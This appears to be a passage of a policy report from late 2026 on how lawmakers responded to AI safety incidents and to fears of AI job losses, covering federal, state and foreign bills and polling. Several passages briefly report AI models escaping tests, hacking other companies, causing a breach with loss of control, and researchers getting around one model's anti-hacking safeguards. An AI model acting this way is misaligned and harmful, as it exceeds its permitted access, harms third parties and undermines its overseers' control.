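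In a September 13 post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) cited rogue agents and experts' warnings as reasons to act, and said he had been hearing about an existential threat for years. Two days later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

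A coalition that included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders on September 16. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They based the request on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. Because the incidents and the insiders' warnings came so close together, we can't tell from the sponsors' stated reasons which mattered more.

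The warnings also led to a bill. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to that statement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

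In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic, an AI company, had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under existing law. He also feared that passing it would use up the opportunity for a stronger law.

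Lawmakers proposed many AI bills, but the full House voted on few of them. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17.

### SAFE AI, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills in the newsletter Transformer. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes the July version of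 the FRONTIER Act to show what changed.

| | FRONTIER (July) | FRONTIER (revised) | SAFE AI | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses models | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private verifiers |
| Power to block models | Temporary orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes, for models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Developers need approval before release |
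| Stronger state laws | Overrides those on transparency, audits and incident reports | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The bills also differ in how they treat a developer's internal use of a model. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model both before the developer used it internally and before its release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had no such test, but it would have required large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and allowed the Secretary of Commerce to suspend that use in an emergency. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and one of the models in the Hugging Face breach had not been released.

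Incident reporting is less controversial. The SAFE AI outline requires it, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act covered loss of control and model theft even if nobody was hurt. That provision would have removed one of the main doubts about whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

The SAFE AI Act is the measure most plausibly prompted by the summer's incidents. Its sponsors published it afterwards and cited them. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Besides requiring the tests before internal use, the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which closely matches Hugging Face's situation.

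Other parts of the SAFE AI draft relate more closely to the warnings. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research. The employees' statement had dealt with AI building its own successors, though no agent in the summer's incidents was doing so. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the draft's other provisions would not apply for 18 months.

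The change on preemption is harder to explain. The June draft, the July bill and the Senate proposal would all have overridden state laws, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The incidents may have made it embarrassing to weaken state protections, as the September coalition had argued. But seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Senate negotiators still planned to override state laws. Two later events could explain the change equally well. Democrats won Congress in November, and Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, was no longer formally on the revised bill.

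### Federal action without Congress

The executive branch moved faster than Congress, and it took its main steps in June, before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face breach. Officials were concerned about how much the newest models could do. At the beginning of the month, President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. It called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

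On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call.

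If Anthropic's account is right, a demonstration of the flaw triggered the most forceful action against an AI model that year, without evidence that anyone had used the flaw to cause harm. Officials could act within days because they already had a law to use, as the nuclear regulator did after Three Mile Island. But export law is an awkward fit for the problem, because controls aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

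Lawfare's analysis describes the order and such interventions together as a licensing system in practice. Hashim and colleagues likewise see the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as formalizing the administration's current approach. The executive practice came first, and a legislator then proposed writing it into law.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This resembles the annual audits in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and it will apply sooner than anything Congress could pass. But it may be easier to undo than a law, since a later administration can drop it without Congress, as one did with the first proposed train-crew rule.

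### Compulsory testing in Britain

British politicians were debating compulsory rules for frontier developers well before AISI's incident. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but after winning the election the party repeatedly delayed a bill. AISI has tested models by agreement with their developers. Supporters of compulsory testing usually argue that a company can otherwise withhold a model, or hand it over too late for testers to find much. Opponents reply that tests are still immature and that developers might launch their models elsewhere first.

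Both sides can cite the summer's events. AISI found new and worrying behaviour in models from two leading companies and published its findings within weeks, which suggests that outside testing is useful. But its own test put strangers at risk. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admitted that it did not reconsider this soon enough as models improved.

AISI has since promised live monitoring, more careful test design and tighter limits on internet access, and intends to have METR, an independent evaluation organisation, review the incident. It could make these changes without an Act of Parliament. A law requiring companies to submit their models would give testers more systems to examine, but it would make the tests safer only if it also set rules for running them.

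## What have fears of AI job losses led lawmakers to do?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced about a dozen bills in response to fears that AI will take jobs, but none of the main ones had become law. Three states had adopted rules requiring employers to say when AI contributes to a mass layoff. Lawmakers began this work before economists had measured any broad loss of jobs to AI, and many of the measures aim to find out whether one is happening.

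### How many jobs has AI replaced so far?

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It records the job cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts from January to November 2025 and 142,393 in the same months of 2026, Giella reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). The 2026 figure was 21 percent of all announced cuts. In November the share was 28 percent, and insurers and makers of consumer products cited AI, as did technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

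Total job cuts over the same period fell by 41 percent from the first eleven months of 2025, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of the drop came from government, where cuts fell by 92 percent, but most other industries also announced fewer. Technology was an exception, with 178,450 cuts, up 16 percent. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October.

The cuts that employers blame on AI are also a small part of all layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about actual layoffs and dismissals, usually counts well over a million a month, and the AI figure is roughly 1 percent of that. Some of the announced cuts may never happen, because an announcement can cover plans for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

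Employers' stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused a layoff. A company often has several reasons, and its investors may prefer to hear about AI than about falling sales. A company worried about its reputation may instead leave AI out. Challenger records what employers say and does not check whether software took over the work. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) compared the count at that point with labour data that gave it little support.

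Economists who study employment records have found less job loss from AI than the announcements suggest. In *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026), a labour economist at the Mercatus Center told a Senate subcommittee in July that the early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss". Young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI did show signs of trouble. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), Palagashvili thought these signs were more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs, and some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out.

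If AI mostly slows hiring, counting layoffs will miss much of the harm. An insurer that stops replacing retiring claims clerks has no layoffs to announce, but it has fewer jobs for new applicants. Walter Buckingham made the same point to Congress during the automation scare. Other witnesses at the July hearing worried more about careers than unemployment. One of them, Justin Heck, said companies that automate the demanding parts of a job may lose the work that trains their future managers.

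The testimony came before the November increase in job cuts attributed to AI, so losses may have grown since. But in 2026 there was still no measured loss comparable to the one from Chinese imports.

### Bills to count the losses

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to ESG Dive. Hawley cited experts' projections that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. Representative Sara Jacobs, who helped introduce a House version in June 2026, gave a more cautious reason, saying "we don't yet know when, how or to what extent" AI will change the workforce.

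Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act a month after the Senate version of the reporting bill. Like that bill, it would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but it relies less on what employers report. The Labor Department would hire AI specialists, set up a research hub and track how workers move between the occupations that AI affects. Federal surveys would include questions about how businesses use AI.

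Palagashvili recommended linking those survey answers to each firm's hiring and wages, so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't. She also wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. These records would show when an insurer stops hiring clerks, which a form about layoffs would not.

Reporting laws depend on someone deciding whether AI caused a layoff. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, federal investigators decided whether trade had caused a layoff, but the AI reporting bills mostly leave the decision to the employer.

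*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, raises the same doubt. It reviews six bills from the year up to March 15, 2026, including the two reporting bills, and finds that their main priorities are training and better data. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers most likely to lose their jobs, and whether pilot programmes, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough if AI's effects are quicker or more severe than those of earlier technologies.

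GovAI's brief warns that lawmakers could waste money by overreacting to a problem that stays small, or leave workers without help by preparing too little. It recommends stronger unemployment insurance, policies that the government can expand as losses grow, and plans for a drastic change in the labour market. Later bills took up the first two ideas, though their sponsors may not have got them from GovAI.

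### Training and longer benefits

One of the six bills, the AI Workforce Training Act from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give companies a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend on training employees in AI, up to $2,500 a year for each employee. The credit would mainly help people who still have a job. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists machine learning, prompt writing and AI ethics among the subjects the training would cover.

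Senator Mark Warner proposed a broader programme in July. His *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would pay for training, credentials that workers can take to another employer, and limited help for people changing jobs. Employers could get grants for keeping workers, moving them to other work or helping them leave if they agreed to plans that include consulting the workers. These conditions would apply only to employers that took grants, and the government could take back any money they misused.

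Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, from October 2026, would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary widely between states (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). If the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, people could draw benefits for up to 52 weeks instead of the usual 26. A "jobseeker's allowance" would support people whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as gig workers.

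Most of Wyden's bill would help people regardless of why they lost their jobs, so no one would have to prove that AI was responsible. The exception is Transition Wages, a programme for people displaced by technological change who are learning new skills. Blake gives two figures for how long this kind of support could last, 26 additional weeks and up to two years. Officials would have to decide who counts as displaced by technology, so the programme could lead to the same disputes as Trade Adjustment Assistance.

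Fear of AI probably did not inspire the bill's main design. Wyden and Senator Michael Bennet, a co-sponsor, had already proposed a jobseeker's allowance in 2021, after the pandemic exposed gaps in unemployment insurance. In his statement on the new bill, Wyden mentions "the looming fear of AI job losses", but he also says the existing system is out of date and needs repair before the next economic crisis. The design looks like one of Kingdon's ready-made solutions that lawmakers have attached to a new problem.

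### Kelly's fund

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24. The bill would make technology companies pay for help for workers. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three new taxes on the largest companies: one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI use (measured by the data that models generate), and one on AI firms' "excess profits".

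The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund. Congress would put in $30 billion at the start, which the fund would repay over time. The fund would finance paid routes into jobs that rely on human judgement, trust or physical presence, and support small businesses. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. Kelly's office did not immediately say how much the taxes might raise.

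The fund would start with public money, so it could help workers before AI profits or job losses became large. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of supporters' statements, former White House digital officer Jason Goldman said the bill would protect workers "before the disruption hits". But the fund could repay the Treasury and keep going only if technology companies stayed profitable.

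The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, also praised the bill. A few weeks earlier, the union's California branch had sued to stop driverless trucks. A state agency can keep those trucks off the road, but there is no single machine it could block to protect workers in hundreds of different office jobs. A union that represents both groups has reason to ask for limits on the technology for drivers and money for office workers.

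### Casar's tax on tokens

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies and tie the size of the tax to the unemployment rate. Each company would pay a percentage of the value of the tokens it sells (the small units of text or other data that AI models process) or a percentage of its revenue from AI, whichever is higher. Osmonbekov gives the starting rates as 2 percent of token value and 3 percent of revenue.

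A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would therefore owe $300 million at the starting rates. It would owe more under the token calculation only if its tokens were worth more than $15 billion, which might happen if it sold them far below their value. Open-weight models need a separate rule, because anyone can download and run them without buying tokens. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a company that used such a model to reduce its workforce costs would pay the tax itself.

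The tax would begin straight away at its starting rates, which would apply while unemployment was 5 percent or lower, as it was in October 2026. As unemployment rose above 5 percent, the rates would increase without another vote in Congress.

A new Work Protection Administration would spend the revenue on grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions to create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The automation commission of 1966 also wanted the government to employ people who could not find work, but it did not propose taxing the machines.

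Linking the tax to unemployment has an advantage over Trade Adjustment Assistance, since nobody has to prove why a particular worker lost a job. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In a recession that began with a banking crisis or an oil shock, AI companies would pay a higher rate just as their customers were cutting back. The tax rate also wouldn't respond to harms that don't raise unemployment, such as when a translator keeps working for half the pay.

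None of the tax bills has a Republican sponsor, and Kelly's had no co-sponsors in late September. Wyden's benefits bill also has only Democratic sponsors, and Blake thought it was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled the Finance Committee. The reporting bills, which cost little and restrict nobody's use of AI, drew support from both parties. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but President Trump could still veto them.

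### State rules on disclosure

States have moved faster, adding questions about AI to the layoff notices that employers already have to file. New York was the first, with Governor Hochul ordering the change in January 2025 and the state's labour department adding a checkbox to its WARN Act notice form in March. According to the National Law Review, employers must indicate on the form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. If it did, they must name the technology.

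In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). Over much of the same period, employers across the country cited AI in public announcements of tens of thousands of job cuts.

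Giella suggests that either AI is not causing the layoffs or employers are not reporting the reason accurately. Both could be partly true. A company can tell investors that AI will let it run with fewer people and still regard a particular round of layoffs as cost-cutting. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The New York result is therefore good evidence that a vague question gets few useful answers, but not of how many jobs AI has replaced.

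A Connecticut statute requires employers that file layoff notices to say whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. It also requires companies to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Governor Ned Lamont signed it in June 2026. The layoff disclosure rule took effect in October, and by early December it was still too soon to judge it.

California asks for the most detailed information. According to *Executive Order N-6-26*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Governor Newsom signed an order in May 2026 to prepare the state for expected job losses from AI. The order told state agencies to review policies and collect information but put no immediate duties on private employers. It also gave one agency 90 days to build a public dashboard on employment, according to Reed Smith's *What’s new in California’s response to AI workforce disruption*.

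In September Newsom signed SB 951, which State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced and the state's labour federation sponsored. *SB 951* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, says policymakers "lack reliable data" on how AI contributes to layoffs and hiring freezes. It also cites reports that more employers were giving AI as a reason for cutting staff. The stated motive was thus both actual layoffs and uncertainty about their cause.

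The bill shrank considerably in the legislature. The May version would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before AI replaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. Displaced workers at larger companies would have had the first chance at other jobs with the same employer, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions. Employers that failed to give notice could have owed up to 60 days' back pay. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

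Legislators removed all of these provisions before the final votes on August 31. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), expands the notice that employers must already give 60 days before a mass layoff, relocation or closure. If AI or other automation was a substantial cause, the employer must list the number of jobs, their occupations and locations, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of system. The state will publish a summary every three months. On hiring, the state only has to produce a study by January 2028.

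The law applies to sites that have had at least 75 workers in the past year. It defines a mass layoff as one affecting at least 50 people within 30 days, so a company that lays off ten people every month would normally not have to file. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the amendment left the thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged. Giella reports that the amendment takes effect in July 2027, although the enacted text gives no starting date and California laws usually take effect in January.

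New York's legislature has also tried to track more than layoffs. In June 2026 it passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). An annual report could reveal a slowdown in hiring that a layoff notice misses. Governor Hochul had not signed the bill by September 4, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) described lawmakers' efforts to get her to act sooner.

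### Germany and South Korea

A 2021 German law gave workers more say over how employers introduce AI. Employers must tell the works council about planned uses of AI, and if the council has to assess an AI system, it can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Workers therefore learn about the technology before it arrives, whereas an American layoff notice comes after the employer has decided to cut jobs. Legislators passed the law mainly to strengthen works councils, so the fear of job losses was at most one of several reasons.

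In 2017, South Korea's government proposed reducing a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called this a robot tax, although it only made a subsidy smaller. A separate package from Wyden would tax data centre operators and, similarly, take away several of their tax benefits, including certain research credits. That would raise the cost of both building and running AI models without setting rules for either.

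### Where the measures act

The table shows whether each measure addresses how models are built, how they are used, or only the consequences. All the measures already in effect began before anyone had measured broad job losses from AI.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it touches | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner–Hawley reporting bill | Not passed | Consequences | Employers report AI-related layoffs |
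| PREPARE Act | Not passed | Consequences, plus research on what AI can do | Partly in advance, through forecasts |
| Warner's transition fund | Not passed | Consequences, and employers' decisions if they accept grants | Before or after a job loss |
| Wyden's benefits bill | Not passed | Consequences | Longest benefits only at 8.5 percent unemployment |
| Kelly's fund | Not passed | Consequences, and use through a tax | Starts before large losses |
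| Casar's tax | Not passed | Consequences, and use through a tax | Starts at once and grows with unemployment |
| New York's checkbox | In effect since March 2025 | Consequences | Before measured losses |
| Connecticut's law | In effect since October 2026 | Consequences, and use in hiring | Before measured losses |
| California's SB 951 | Signed, not yet in effect | Consequences | Passed before measured losses |
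| Germany's works council law | In effect since 2021 | Use | Before measured losses |

None of these measures sets rules for how developers build or test a model. The PREPARE Act comes closest in subject, because it would fund research into what models can do. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reports that the bill would provide $7 million over five years for a prize competition to develop ways of measuring which tasks and occupations AI can automate. Researchers would be testing models' abilities, as safety evaluators also do, but mainly to forecast which workers need retraining. The bill would not require developers to change anything, even if a model proved alarmingly capable.

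In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a jobs-related bill that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half of their stock to a public fund. The fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and support education, health care and housing. Roll Call notes that the plan includes voting shares, so the government could in principle use its votes to influence how the companies build their models. The bill had no co-sponsors in September.

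A House draft of June 2026 addressed both jobs and safety. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, a law firm's guide for employers, it covered layoffs, the monitoring of AI's effects on work, the treatment of workers who raise concerns about AI, and the safety of frontier models. The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, concentrated on frontier models.

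Other lawmakers have put jobs and safety in separate bills from the start. The AI plan that Kelly published in 2025 discussed both, but the bill that followed deals with taxes and help for workers. Jacobs has sponsored Casar's tax, the House version of the reporting bill and the SAFE AI Act, which are separate bills with different co-sponsors.

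## What decides whether jobs or safety gets lawmakers' attention?

In December 2026, Congress had bills on both AI job losses and AI safety but had time to vote on few of them. Which kind members take up first depends partly on what voters notice and partly on who stands to gain or lose from a law.

### The case for jobs

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (February 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that employment could come to dominate the politics of AI. Voters would notice job losses, because people know when they or their friends lose work and the news covers unemployment closely. AI could affect many industries and regions at once, so most people might know somebody who had lost a job to it. Job security influences how people vote, and politicians have long campaigned on it. When executives launched Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, they promised scientific breakthroughs,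 but reporters kept asking about jobs.

Leicht expected parties to turn to policies they already had, from negotiated job guarantees to bans on automating some tasks. A government could also stop helping the industry, for instance by ending easy permits. He thought parties might do this even before large job losses. His list includes more restrictions than American legislators have usually adopted after job losses.

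In a later essay, *AI & Jobs*, Leicht predicted that Democrats would be more likely than Republicans to turn against AI over jobs. Many Democrats already campaign against large corporations, and the Trump administration has tied itself closely to AI companies. The most exposed workers also tend to be young, urban and in office jobs, so many of them vote Democratic. Republicans could answer that building data centres creates blue-collar work.

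However, the Republican coalition includes both technology executives who want faster progress and populists who promise to protect American workers. The two sides fought in December 2024 over visas for skilled foreign workers, and Leicht thought the executives came out somewhat ahead. He also warned that job losses might not lead to AI regulation, since a party can campaign on jobs without regulating the technology.

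### The case for safety

A safety incident often gives legislators a date and a company to blame. The July breach gave House members an occasion to introduce two bills they had probably already prepared. By contrast, nobody could say when software began to replace junior accountants.

Safety incidents may not keep that advantage. Monthly employment figures bring job losses back into the news even when nothing dramatic has happened, whereas by the next election voters may have forgotten an incident that hurt nobody.

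Blame can be hard to assign after a safety incident too. Major outages disrupted banking, air travel and email in the autumn of 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). The outages added to fears of attacks using AI tools, but the Trump administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks. Some lawmakers wanted Trump to bring back the Biden-era Cyber Safety Review Board to review the outages. If investigators can't establish whether AI played a part in an outage, it helps supporters of an AI law little more than a layoff that AI may or may not have caused.

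### Supporters and opponents

Unions provide organised support for job measures, such as California's law on AI layoff notices, while safety measures mostly lack organised support. But few private-sector employees belong to a union, and unions differ in what they want from an AI law. Some have asked for limits on machines and others for money or training.

Safety measures rely more on research groups, advocacy organisations and worried employees of AI companies. These groups have sometimes looked for allies in the labour movement. Leicht notes that safety advocates sought support from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, for SB 1047, the vetoed California safety bill.

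Industry opposition is probably a bigger obstacle to limits on layoffs than to safety rules. A rule on frontier models applies to a handful of developers, but a rule on layoffs can affect employers in every industry. AI companies also disagree about regulation. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, reported in June that supporters and opponents of AI were spending tens of millions of dollars on the campaigns, and that the spending reflected these divisions. Benefits for laid-off workers are easier to pass than limits on automation if they are paid for out of general taxation, because employers then have less reason to object.

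Candidates who favoured regulation did well that November. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee backing such candidates, won all six races in which it spent money (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Six races is a small sample, though, and the committee may have chosen ones it expected to win.

### Party advantage

The sponsors of the job bills partly fit Leicht's prediction, since Republicans have joined the reporting bills but not the bills to tax AI companies. Democrats have also used economic arguments against federal preemption of state AI laws. Perriello (2026), in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, drew on conversations from the campaign trail to compare preemption to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that many workers blame for factory closures.

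Members of both parties have sponsored safety bills such as the *AI Kill Switch Act*, but voters are less united than they used to be. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives had this worry in 2023. By 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives did. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in September, when 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

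If this continues, Republican legislators may see less reason to support safety bills. But many conservative voters are still worried, and some prominent figures on the right oppose the industry. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, cites the left-wing senator and Trump's former strategist as an example of the alliances AI has produced.

When one party has an advantage on a subject, the subject can get more attention but also become harder to pass a law on. A party that expects to win votes on AI and jobs will talk about it often, but it may need the other party's votes to enact anything. A subject on which neither party has an advantage is easier to agree on, though party leaders have less reason to spend time on it. Neither party had a clear advantage on AI as a whole in September 2026. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026),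 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

### What members of parliament propose

The broadest evidence on how politicians discuss AI and work comes from Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026). They collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and Brazil.

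A keyword search in many languages picked out 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. A language model then identified 5,317 that connected AI to work. It labelled whether each one presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. The model's input did not include the speaker's party. The researchers checked the labels against human coding. In the main check, on 538 speeches, the model and the human coder agreed 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work, and somewhat less often on the finer labels.

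Most of the responses speakers proposed (55.2 percent) were meant to expand AI through enablement and investment, such as help for firms adopting AI or money for computing infrastructure. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent, and training 20.6 percent. Compensation, which covered shorter working hours and basic income as well as unemployment benefits, made up 2.3 percent.

These are shares of the responses proposed in speeches about AI and work, which made up less than 1 percent of all speeches even in 2026. The subject is growing, as Leicht expected. Work came up in 18.0 percent of AI speeches in 2023 and 33.8 percent in early 2026.

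The American pattern in which job losses lead to compensation may still hold for AI, despite the 2.3 percent. Most of the speeches came before anyone had measured broad job losses from AI, and legislators may not discuss relief until many people need it. They can also improve unemployment insurance without mentioning AI. And a party can call for regulation in speeches for years, then vote for a benefits bill because that is what a majority will accept.

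The regulation category also covers more than its name suggests. Its largest topic was copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media, at 36.1 percent, followed by safeguards against job losses at 27.2 percent. The category also includes taxes meant to discourage employers from replacing workers, so Representative Casar's AI tax might count as regulation.

Parties differed mainly in whether they saw AI as a threat. The table covers speeches that took a clear view, and a speech could mention both threats and opportunities.

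| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Leading response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine in ten speeches | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | About even between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enablement and investment |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | An opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 percent of speeches | Enablement and investment |

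The radical right's position is surprising because other studies find that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national strength and competitiveness fit these parties' usual message better than workplace rules do. Training was about equally common in every party family.

Governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after the researchers controlled for party family, country and year. Leicht similarly expected Republicans to have trouble running against a technology that was spreading while they were in power. Neither the study nor the American case can show that being in power changes a party's position. If it does, a party that campaigns against AI job losses may become less hostile to AI after it wins.

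### Agreement and priorities in polls

Large majorities of Americans say they worry about both harms. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority in its approach to AI, and about as many wanted the same for keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, found that 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. It also found that 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When respondents had to choose, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own,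 which suggests that much of the public's fear of catastrophe is about misuse.

Respondents can say yes to all of these questions without giving anything up. Someone can want the government to protect workers and control AI but still base their vote on another issue, such as the price of petrol. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a preprint from May 2026, reports that many people fear losing their jobs to AI, that a majority seems optimistic about its overall effect, and that responses vary with how the survey is framed.

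AI looks much less important when voters name their own priorities. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten midterm voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Earlier that year, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, noted in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest poll on the country's most important issues. McGuire still predicts that AI will be the top issue of the 2028 presidential election, as both job losses and dangerous misuse begin to affect people personally.

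Poll questions about people's priorities may understate concern about AI job losses in particular. A bookkeeper who fears being replaced by software might well answer "the economy", and pollsters could not tell that AI was the reason. Someone who fears human extinction has no similarly common answer to give.

### Do fears of automation change what people want?

Workers whose jobs are at high risk of automation tend to support compensation, according to research that Chueri and Törnberg summarise. They also cite studies that found public support for slowing technological change or regulating AI. But these workers may differ from other people in many ways, so researchers have also run experiments that vary the information people receive.

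Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments with American workers for *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022). Information about automation convinced participants that it threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

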